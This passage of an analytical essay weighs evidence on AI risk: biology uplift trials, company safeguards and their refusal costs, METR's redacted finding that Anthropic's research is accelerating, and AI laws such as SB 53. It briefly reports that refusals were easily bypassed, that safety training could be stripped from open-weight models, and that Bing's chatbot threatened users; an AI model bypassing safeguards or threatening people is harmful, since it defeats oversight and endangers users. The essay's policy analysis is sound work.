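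This weakened the argument that chatbots knew only what was in textbooks. But the benchmark was evidence about knowledge of laboratory work, not about people's ability to do it. A model that can diagnose a failed experiment from an expert's description may still be of little use to a beginner who can't tell that the experiment has failed.

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had. These included filters to block a narrow range of conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and better security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic's policy required these measures for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make such weapons. The company had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could not rule it out as it had for earlier models.

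In one of Anthropic's trials, people with access to Opus 4 wrote plans that scored about two and a half times as high as those of people with only the internet. Like RAND's study, the trial measured planning, not laboratory work.

OpenAI did much the same on 17 July 2025 when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as if it could and added its strongest safeguards for biology.

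In effect, the two companies now required a model to be shown to be safe before they would release it without the extra protection. This was a reasonable response to the evidence of mid-2025, because the benchmark and the planning trials suggested danger and no large study had tested laboratory work. The measures were also narrow, and the companies could relax the filters if better evidence proved reassuring.

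### The laboratory trial

The evidence on laboratory work had been thin until then. Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024) report in *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* that researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory began testing GPT-4o as a laboratory assistant in July 2024. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot study. According to Hong and colleagues, the few published studies of this kind were short or had no more than ten participants.

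A trial run by the research organisation Active Site, with 153 participants, began five weeks after Anthropic's decision to introduce new safeguards. Participants could use models including Claude Opus 4, without its safety filters, so the trial directly tested whether one of the models that had prompted the safeguards would help novices.

Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without, so Hong and colleagues also looked at how far the other participants got. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Of those with AI, 68.8% succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the AI group finished about six days sooner.

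Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap for cell growing was 79.7% to 62.5%, which was statistically significant on its own. It would not be significant after the correction that OpenAI applied to its study, because the researchers tested four tasks separately, which would lower the threshold to 1.25%. Anyone who accepts that correction for OpenAI's study should be equally cautious here. The 22 steps are also not independent evidence, since a person who fails an early step can't reach the later ones.

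A statistical model that combined all the tasks estimated that people with AI succeeded at the core sequence 1.32 times as often as people without it, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% chance that AI helped at all. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, which is a reason for some caution. They had registered the main comparison in advance, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. These safeguards matter because one of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, which had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

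The trial also showed why AI did not help more. The models often gave wrong answers on a task that involved choosing DNA fragments, and beginners struggled to get useful advice from them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to see AI as less helpful, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

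*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which came out the same month, found by contrast that AI greatly improved novices' results on biology tasks done on a computer. Scale Labs, which helped run the study, reports that novices with AI consistently beat those with internet search and did better than trained experts on several benchmarks.

Both results can be right, because AI can give people a great deal of knowledge that they still lack the skill to use in a laboratory. This supports the second test in *Propaganda or Science*, that missing information has to be a serious obstacle. It also means that a high score on a biology benchmark is weak evidence that a novice could make a weapon.

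The laboratory trial gave officials who read it in February 2026 reason to worry less about novices using the models of mid-2025. But it could not rule out that AI doubled novices' chances of success, so it gave no strong reason to remove a safeguard that imposed little burden. If Anthropic had waited for the result before adding its filters, Opus 4 would have gone without them for almost nine months, and the company would still have lacked a clear answer.

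### Experts and newer models

The trial is much weaker evidence about people who already know some biology, because its participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. A trained biologist is more likely to notice a wrong answer and to know what to ask next, so the mistakes that held novices back might delay an expert by only a few minutes.

OpenAI's study seems to support this, since the biologists gained more than three times as much accuracy as the students. But the biologists had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent time trying to get past its refusals. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of expertise from that of the better model.

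Even if AI multiplied everyone's chance of success by the same factor, experts would gain more percentage points than novices. At a factor of 1.4, the trial's estimate for a typical task, a novice's chance of completing the core sequence would rise from 6.6% to 9.2%. Someone with enough training to succeed 40% of the time would go to 56%, a gain about six times as large. There are far fewer such people than novices, so an official would also need to know how many people in each group might attempt an attack, which no laboratory trial can measure.

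A reassuring result about an old model also goes out of date quickly (see the sections on discounting and waiting). By December 2026 the leading models were more than a year newer than most of those in the trial. They may make fewer of the mistakes that misled participants, and people may have become better at using them. For example, four in ten of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped a model spot a problem. But more practice with AI might not have helped much, because participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

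Repeating the trial with novices would still be worthwhile, but it would leave the question about experts open. Officials would learn more from a trial of trained biologists using current models. More of the participants would succeed, so the results would be less noisy than those of another novice trial of the same size.

### What the early studies got right, and what acting on them cost

The 2023 studies were right that refusals were easy to bypass and that safety training could be removed cheaply from a model with public weights. Refusals still seem weak. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that safeguards did not meaningfully hinder novices, although the dual-use tasks in its benchmarks may fall outside the narrow range that the newest filters are meant to block.

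Soice and colleagues were wrong, or at least far too early, to suggest that chatbots would make dangerous viruses accessible to people with little or no laboratory training. In a trial two years later, about one in 20 novices completed tasks that resembled only part of the process, even with much better models, a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks. Amodei's forecast is harder to judge because he expected the danger to arrive between mid-2025 and mid-2026, and the trial tested models that dated from the start of that period.

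The early studies misled readers of press releases and newspapers more than they misled policymakers. Officials mostly responded with measures that made sense even with weak evidence. The bills called for assessments and plans, and Congress did not pass them. The executive order required some testing and paperwork from companies until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A legal restriction on open models would have been far more burdensome, and the US government decided against one.

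The drawbacks of the companies' own safeguards were easier to measure. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic reported that an early version of its filters made the model refuse about one more request in every 260 and used 24% more computing power. In January 2026 it described a version that needed only about 1% more computing power and refused far fewer harmless requests. The filters can still seriously hinder people whose legitimate research sets them off. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* suggests that plausible but wrong answers often deter misuse better than refusals, but they would be worse for honest researchers, who might not discover the mistake until an experiment had failed.

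The weak study designs of 2023 also wasted time. Critics and defenders spent months arguing about whether chatbots had told the students anything they couldn't have found with a search engine. Giving three more groups of students an hour to search the internet without chatbots would have provided a first answer.

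## How much weight can a claim carry when outsiders cannot check it?

Critics of the 2023 biology exercises could read how the researchers had run them, so they noticed that a comparison with internet search was missing. Critics have much less to examine when a claim about AI rests on an executive's opinion, a chatbot's answer or a company's private data.

### A forecast based on three executives

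In May 2025 European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen predicted that AI would approach human reasoning "next year". The Commission later disclosed that the forecast rested on remarks by three technology executives. In November more than 70 AI scientists asked her to withdraw it, as RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reports. They accused her of promoting "AI hype" and urged her to examine companies' marketing claims and look for impartial evidence. One of them, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, warned that such hype could lead the Commission to propose harmful policies and waste public money.

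A Commission spokesperson answered that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for 2026, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested and that responsible planning means preparing for different scenarios. This is sensible, but von der Leyen had given only one outcome and one date.

The scientists had a strong case that the Commission lacked an adequate source, which is a separate question from whether the forecast was right. Technology executives benefit when governments and investors expect rapid progress, so they might well have made the same remarks even if it were not coming. Suppose there was a 95% chance of hearing such remarks if AI was about to approach human reasoning, and an 80% chance if it was not. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, and an official who had thought the forecast 20% likely should have raised that to about 23%. Remarks from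 three executives are not much better evidence than remarks from one, since the executives have similar incentives and know what the others are predicting.

The ratio is probably above 1, because executives see models before the public does and a forecast that fails within a year may embarrass them. But an official can't tell from the remark alone how much private knowledge went into it.

The Commission could have used METR's graph, which was then two months old. The best model at the time had a time horizon of about an hour. If that kept doubling every seven months, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take people about a working day by the end of 2026. This claim is much narrower than von der Leyen's, but critics could have examined the tasks, the human completion times and the trend line, as Witkin later did.

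The forecast turned out much better than its source. In November 2026 researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. On 2 December Anthropic published a five-page paper in which its model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. In the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), 25 Fields Medal winners accepted that AI could now solve major problems. They were criticising AI companies, so they had no obvious reason to flatter the companies.

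Leading models could also complete software tasks about a working week long, but they fell short on Epoch AI's office tasks and METR's test of philosophical judgement. The phrase "approach human reasoning" is too vague to score exactly. Von der Leyen was right about mathematics and much of programming, where AI did more than approach human reasoning, but she was at best partly right about work in general.

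This doesn't refute the scientists' letter, which asked for better evidence, but it does mean that an official who gave the executives' claims no weight would have been overconfident in the other direction. The executives' success should count the next time they make a forecast, provided that someone also counts their failures, because an executive who predicts every year that a breakthrough will come the next year will eventually be right.

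### ChatGPT's estimate of job losses

*The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff, October 2025) estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. Senator Bernie Sanders's staff on the Senate's health and labour committee produced the estimate by giving ChatGPT the federal government's descriptions of jobs across the whole economy and asking it to predict which tasks AI and automation could perform. ChatGPT predicted the loss of 89% of fast food and counter jobs, 64% of accounting jobs and 40% of nursing jobs.

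The staff disclosed where the number came from and wrote that no one knows what will happen, that their analysis had all of ChatGPT's limitations, and that it described one possible future in which companies pursue automation aggressively. But they also put "Nearly 100 Million" in the subtitle, and their table puts fast food job losses at 3,310,372, which makes a guess look like an exact count.

Anyone can ask ChatGPT the same question, but that would not show how it arrived at 89%. ChatGPT has no measurements from 2035, so its answer probably draws on articles and earlier forecasts in its training data and may repeat their mistakes. The staff also cited a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a 2023 estimate by the consultancy McKinsey. If ChatGPT learned from similar predictions, its agreement with them adds little evidence.

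The step from tasks to jobs is another weakness. If AI could do 40% of a nurse's tasks, a hospital might employ fewer nurses, but it might also keep them all and treat more patients. Earlier forecasts show how much the method matters. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Three years later, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn took into account how tasks vary between people in the same occupation, and put the figure at 9%.

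The staff could have tested the method by asking the question many times, with different wordings and different chatbots. Widely scattered answers would have shown that the total was meaningless, but agreement would have been less conclusive, because chatbots are trained on much of the same text. A test on a past decade would also be hard to trust, since the chatbot's training data may include what happened.

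The staff used the estimate to support a long list of policies, including a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay, a tax on companies that automate, at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave, a ban on share buybacks and a requirement that large companies give workers at least 20% of their stock. Sanders had supported several of these before the staff asked ChatGPT for the estimate. An estimate of ten million lost jobs would probably not have changed his view of family leave, so the staff's estimate was not really evidence for that policy. It matters more for the tax, because Congress could discourage useful machines if it overestimated the damage they would do.

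The staff quoted company documents that are better evidence than ChatGPT's table, though some are more reliable than others. JPMorganChase expected to cut 10% of its operations staff, and warned in a financial filing that displacement by AI could affect morale and retention. That warning is more credible because companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors in such filings, and because it doesn't make the bank look good. Aurora told investors that its self-driving trucks could cut customers' driver costs by about 24% to 40%, which is a sales pitch. Outsiders can look up both documents and see later whether the cuts happened. Neither document supports a total of 100 million, but an official could learn more from a few hundred such documents than from ChatGPT's table.

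### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is a harder case, because METR is a competent and fairly independent judge but could not publish most of its best evidence. A METR team worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in the combined hours of two or three full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

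The main measurement that METR could publish uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR ultimately estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had sped up by a factor of about 2, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

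METR could also confidently rule out one explanation, faster growth in the computing power used for training. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR's researchers guessed that AI itself caused most of the acceleration, though they disagreed on some points. They found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, holding progress back.

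The terms of the assessment let Anthropic remove any information that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information, say whether its findings depended on it, and share its broadest conclusions about risk. The missing material includes intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said that publishing this material could speed up other AI developers.

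Some parts of the argument that AI R&D is accelerating are much easier for readers to check than others. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the scores of public models alone might reflect a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with no other change in pace. Scores from Anthropic's unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible, but outsiders cannot test those models. They also can't see why METR thinks AI is responsible for most of the acceleration.

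### Hidden evidence and biased evidence

Redaction stops readers from checking METR's reasoning, but it doesn't alter the evidence METR used to reach its conclusion. A bigger danger is that the company might choose what the evaluator sees. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion about it. The check wasn't about the pace of progress, but its removal shows that Anthropic controlled METR's access.

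An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had stricter terms. It relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

A published approval need not be weaker evidence because the company could have blocked a bad review. Suppose an honest reviewer would approve a safe model 90% of the time and an unsafe one 30% of the time. If the company publishes every approval, an approval triples the odds that the model is safe, whether or not the company would have suppressed a bad review. Secretly choosing among several reviews does more harm. If the company commissions five independent reviews and publishes just one approval, the odds rise by a factor of only about 1.2. Officials therefore need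 to know how many reviews a company has commissioned, including unpublished ones.

A reviewer may also soften criticism to stay on good terms with the company. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but it received free use of the company's models for this work. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its access to companies in future. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that meets these conditions could still lose its access if it needs the company's permission to do its work.

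METR's record is some reassurance. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. It found that Anthropic's staff survey was too small and too badly designed to show much, and that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. An evaluator that only wanted to please the company would probably not have published these criticisms.

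### Which way does the company's interest point?

A statement deserves more weight if it goes against the speaker's interest. Suppose a company would admit to a problem 30% of the time when the problem exists, and 3% of the time when it doesn't. An admission is then ten times as likely if the problem exists, and should raise an official's belief that it does from 50% to 91%. A denial is much weaker evidence. The company would deny the problem 70% of the time when it exists and 97% of the time when it doesn't, so a denial should lower the official's belief only from 50% to about 42%.

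It is often unclear whether a claim serves an AI company's interests. When Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, he was admitting that his product might do great harm, which might worry a regulator, but also saying how much work it could do, which might please an investor.

Anthropic had reasons to make its acceleration look either large or small. It was preparing for what could be the largest public share sale ever, and rapid progress would appeal to buyers. But its safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. A figure just below two would let the company say it had not reached the threshold.

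In August Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report. There the company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two, and METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. The public statement matched the company's best guess but hid how close that guess was to two.

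METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An official who had only the August statement should have treated it, like the denial in the example, as weak evidence that the pace was below two.

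Anthropic has since moved towards METR's view. In the filing for its share sale, it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, wrote to a British parliamentary committee that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. For a regulator, these are admissions and deserve some weight, but less than the ratio of 10 in the example, because the company made them while it was raising money.

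### What forecasters did with the number

METR's estimate helped change the AI Futures Project's forecasts within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. They define a superhuman AI researcher as one so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group had several reasons for the change, but called METR's report the biggest.

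They calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a figure that high by November 2026 below 4%. Raising that chance from 4% to 80% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 96, which is more than METR's published uncertainty allows. If the range from 1.3 to 3 covers 80% of the likely errors, METR would be only about 3.4 times as likely to report a pace of 2 when the true pace is 2 as when it is 1.2.

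A sharp revision could still be right if the forecasters' model put the chance too low, and Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons it might have. They also used other evidence, including a graph of how much of Anthropic's research was automated and employees' reports of how much AI sped up their work. But this evidence also came from Anthropic, so it is not fully independent of METR's estimate.

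Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, went further and estimated how much AI must be speeding up individual researchers. Growth in computing power also drives progress, so if AI doubles the overall pace without speeding up that growth, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so their labour must speed up even more. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour is the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because new ideas get harder to find.

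Squaring also magnifies errors in the original estimate. If half of earlier progress came from more computing power, an overall pace of 1.3 implies that labour is 2.6 times as fast, and a pace of 3 implies that it is 25 times as fast, before the adjustment for harder ideas. Cotra notes that a tenfold speed-up is close to the speed-up of about 12 that Anthropic's staff report. This agreement is weak support, because the developers in METR's first trial thought AI was making them faster when it was slowing them down.

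Mowshowitz had not expected so many people to be surprised, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this kind of acceleration for months. He thought those now changing their minds had made a mistake earlier. He has a point, because discounting a claim too heavily when the speaker has a stake in it can do as much harm as believing it. But officials had few ways to tell a true warning from a sales pitch until METR looked at the data.

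### Discounting a result nobody outside can check

The formula for discounting a flawed study also works for METR's estimate. Suppose an analyst's prior estimate is that Anthropic is progressing 1.2 times as fast as before, in line with the 1.15 to 1.3 that, according to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year. The analyst thinks it twice as likely that this is right to within a factor of 1.4 as that it is further off. The analyst reads METR's range as an 80% interval, and then adds a bias term for flaws that the redactions may hide:

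| Spread of hidden bias | Adjusted estimate of the pace | Chance that the pace is at least twice the old one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 times | 15% |
| A factor of 1.3 | 1.5 times | 12% |
| A factor of 2 | 1.3 times | 8% |

Without METR's report, the last figure would be about 6%. Moderate suspicion about the redacted evidence changes the answer only slightly, because METR's range is already wide. The prior matters more. An analyst who allowed for a factor-of-two error in the prior would arrive at about 1.7 times, with a 35% chance that the pace had doubled, even with a hidden bias of 1.3.

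None of these results justifies treating two as an established fact. With a hidden bias of a factor of two, the chance is 8%, which is too low even for a measure worth taking at 10%, such as paying for a second assessment. The other results are high enough to justify that measure, but not one that needs a probability of 50%.

The formula doesn't account for the gap between benchmarks and real work. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, which a computer can often score. If messier research has sped up much less, even a perfect estimate for the benchmarks would be too high for Anthropic's research as a whole.

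### Who else should see the data?

A second independent reader could reduce the doubt about the redactions without making anything public. On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full report. White refused a week later, saying the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. She accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing.

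Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted there was a case for not publishing the material but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also said Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

Mowshowitz urged the U.S. Congress to get the full report and whatever else Anthropic knows, and endorsed journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena the company. He would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of having the report at all.

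Anthropic's reason for secrecy has merit. If a method for improving models faster became public, competitors could copy it and the acceleration that worries Byrne would spread. That is a good argument against publishing the method, but a much weaker one against showing it to a few people who are bound to secrecy. The argument is also weaker for a forecast of next year's benchmark scores, which would reveal less about how to build a model than a description of the algorithms behind those scores.

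Members of a parliamentary committee are unlikely to be able to judge estimates of algorithmic progress. They would need technical advisers who don't work for Anthropic or METR and who could see the raw data as well as the unredacted text. The advisers would first need to find out why METR settled on two when the comparison with all developers gave 1.4, and whether the hidden evidence for AI's role comes from measurements or from what Anthropic's staff believe.

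## How much proof should AI regulation need, and can rules produce better evidence?

Byrne could only ask Anthropic for the evidence behind METR's estimate, but a legislature can require companies to collect evidence and hand it over. Since 2024, politicians and researchers have disagreed about how much proof of danger legislators need before imposing such a requirement.

### The fight over SB 1047

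The disagreement became prominent with SB 1047, a bill that California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether such a model could cause a catastrophe, take reasonable steps to prevent one, and be able to shut the model down as long as it was under their control.

In August Zoe Lofgren, the most senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, asked Wiener to set the bill aside for further study. In her letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she objected that the standard tests the bill relied on did not exist yet. She also saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and preferred to deal with harms already visible, such as discrimination and misinformation. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed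 back on California's AI bill* (2024), a group of House Democrats led by Lofgren made a similar case in a second letter a week later.

Seventeen academics turned this into a general principle on 24 September. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) wrote that evidence of a risk should meet a "high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy", but they did not define either phrase. In the meantime, they wanted more research, more openness from companies, and a plan for how policy should respond to possible discoveries about AI.

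Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill five days later. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) insisted that a California law must rest on "empirical evidence and science", but also that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. An essay in Transformer explained that it is hard to do both because the clearest proof that AI can cause a catastrophe would be a catastrophe, which such a law is supposed to prevent. In a statement on the California State Senate website, Wiener denied that his bill lacked an empirical basis.

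### What a high standard of proof leaves out

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that governments need evidence, but argue that a government that demands strong evidence before it acts will neglect risks that are hard to measure. Researchers can easily count how often a chatbot insults an ethnic group, for example, but they have much more trouble measuring subtler prejudice in its answers, or its effects on a whole society.

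It will also neglect whatever has not happened yet. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Even if one flight in 25 ended in disaster, nine successes in a row would happen 69% of the time, so the streak was weak evidence of safety. Better evidence was available, because seals in the shuttle's boosters had been damaged on earlier flights and engineers had warned against the launch the night before. Officials who want early warnings therefore need to hear about near misses as well as disasters.

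Companies also influence which evidence exists. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in early 2023. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because the documents might help someone sue them. Much academic research has industry ties too. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a study of a few leading universities, where 88% of AI faculty had at some time worked for large technology companies or received money from them. This makes undisclosed ties a problem, though it doesn't show that the faculty's results are biased. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen academics who called for a high standard of proof had ties to AI companies that their article did not list.

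### Does the comparison with tobacco hold?

Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have used demands for proof to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science "too uncertain to justify drastic action". Casper and colleagues print these statements beside a passage from the second letter by Lofgren's group and ask readers to guess who wrote each one.

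The comparison is unfair to Lofgren, although the passages sound alike. The passage says that current evidence does not justify a precaution. Lofgren made nearly the same point about openly released models in her own letter a week earlier, and supported it with the federal review that had just advised against restricting them. She also called for action on other harms from AI.

The evidence was also different. By 1964 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco industry was disputing a strong case. Some fossil fuel companies misled the public even though their own researchers had predicted serious harm. In 2024 the evidence that AI could cause mass casualties really was weak, as the early studies of biological weapons show. The comparison would be much closer if AI companies were hiding evidence of danger, but outsiders have little chance of finding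 that out without disclosure rules.

AI companies' incentives are also more mixed. Hiscott points out that some AI industry leaders stress the dangers themselves, which tobacco executives did not do. A cynical explanation is that these AI leaders want regulators to depend on their advice.

Using tobacco and fossil fuels as examples also biases the comparison, because both turned out to be dangerous. Industries also ask for more proof when an alarm is false. In the 1990s the makers of silicone breast implants denied that implants caused autoimmune disease, and a review by the US Institute of Medicine later found no good evidence that they did. Suppose an industry would demand more proof 95% of the time if its product were dangerous and 90% of the time if it were harmless. An official who thought the danger was 50% likely should then raise that estimate to about 51% after hearing the demand.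 S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, overstated the case when he called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

We can thus learn little from history about whether AI is dangerous, but more about what happens when an industry controls the evidence about its own products. The other side came to accept the part of the argument about industry control.

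### Where the two sides agree

Bommasani's group, with a few new members, published a fuller position in July 2025. They acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had exploited uncertainty, and this time they listed their own company ties. They noted that fields differ in what they count as evidence. Health officials rely mainly on trials and observational data, while economic officials also use theory and forecasts. AI policy has no settled method for deciding which studies are credible or for combining studies that conflict. The group wanted evidence that officials can act on, by which they meant studies of marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines.

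Most importantly, they proposed that governments help produce this evidence by encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, collecting reports of harm, and protecting outside researchers who test models in good faith from bans or lawsuits.

Casper and colleagues want much the same. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule will improve understanding.

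They list 15 such measures, including model registration, risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them by February 2025 and the United States only one, a government AI safety institute.

The remaining disagreement is narrower than the dispute over SB 1047 suggests. Bommasani's group warns against using computing power alone to decide which models a rule covers. Casper and colleagues reply that a badly chosen threshold does little harm in a process rule, because at worst some companies do unnecessary paperwork.

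### How much proof a reporting rule needs

The earlier calculations about waiting show why a reporting rule should need less proof than a safeguard. In the running example, the safeguard is worth adding if the chance of danger is above 20%. Suppose a reporting rule costs 1 and prevents no harm itself, but gives officials information as good as a study that is right 80% of the time. That information is worth 2.8 to an official who initially puts the chance of danger at 10%, 9.6 to one who puts it at 20%, and 6.4 to one who puts it at 30%.

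The reporting rule is worth adopting if an official initially puts the probability of danger between about 7% and 47%. An official who puts it at 10% should therefore oppose the safeguard but support the reporting rule. Below 7%, even an alarming report would hardly ever change the decision, so a process rule still needs some evidence of danger, though not much. Above 47%, the official should add the safeguard without waiting for reports.

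This assumes the reports arrive in time and are as informative as a fairly good study. Neither is certain under the laws American states have passed.

### What California's law will reveal

After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li, one of the seventeen academics, and other experts to help analyse where advanced AI was heading, as Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the state then put key elements of an expert group's report into SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws, and the White House negotiated a voluntary agreement with six companies:

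| Measure | Start | Incident reports | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Within 72 hours | Not required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | Required | Every year |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026, with first deadlines on 31 December | Not among its four commitments | Companies agree to hire an auditor |

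The New York details come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its strictest duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Newsom signed it even though he had criticised SB 1047 for a very similar approach, selecting models by cost and computing power. Each of these developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, including the results and how much outsiders were involved.

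Officials will learn most from the rules on models that companies use internally. Companies must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from this use, normally every three months. Before this law, California officials had no regular source of information about the most advanced models before their release.

But these summaries are exempt from public records requests, so outside researchers cannot check them the way Witkin checked METR's graph. The summaries will be of little use unless the office employs people who can judge them. Companies may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, though they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

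Under SB 53, a model's output doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if people can find substantially the same information elsewhere, for example with a search engine. The 2023 biology exercises lacked this comparison. A company that takes this rule seriously needs a comparison group before it can decide whether a model adds to the danger.

The law can also make companies' existing statements more informative, because it forbids materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk. In the earlier example, a company denied a real problem 70% of the time, so its denial lowered an official's estimate of the chance of a problem only from 50% to about 42%. If fear of a penalty led the company to deny a real problem only 40% of the time, a denial would lower the estimate to about 29%.

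Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. Anthropic's claim in August 2026 that AI had "not yet" doubled the pace of the company's research would probably qualify, since it matched the company's best guess. Officials should therefore expect fewer outright falsehoods but not much more openness about uncertainty.

### Why few incidents may reach officials

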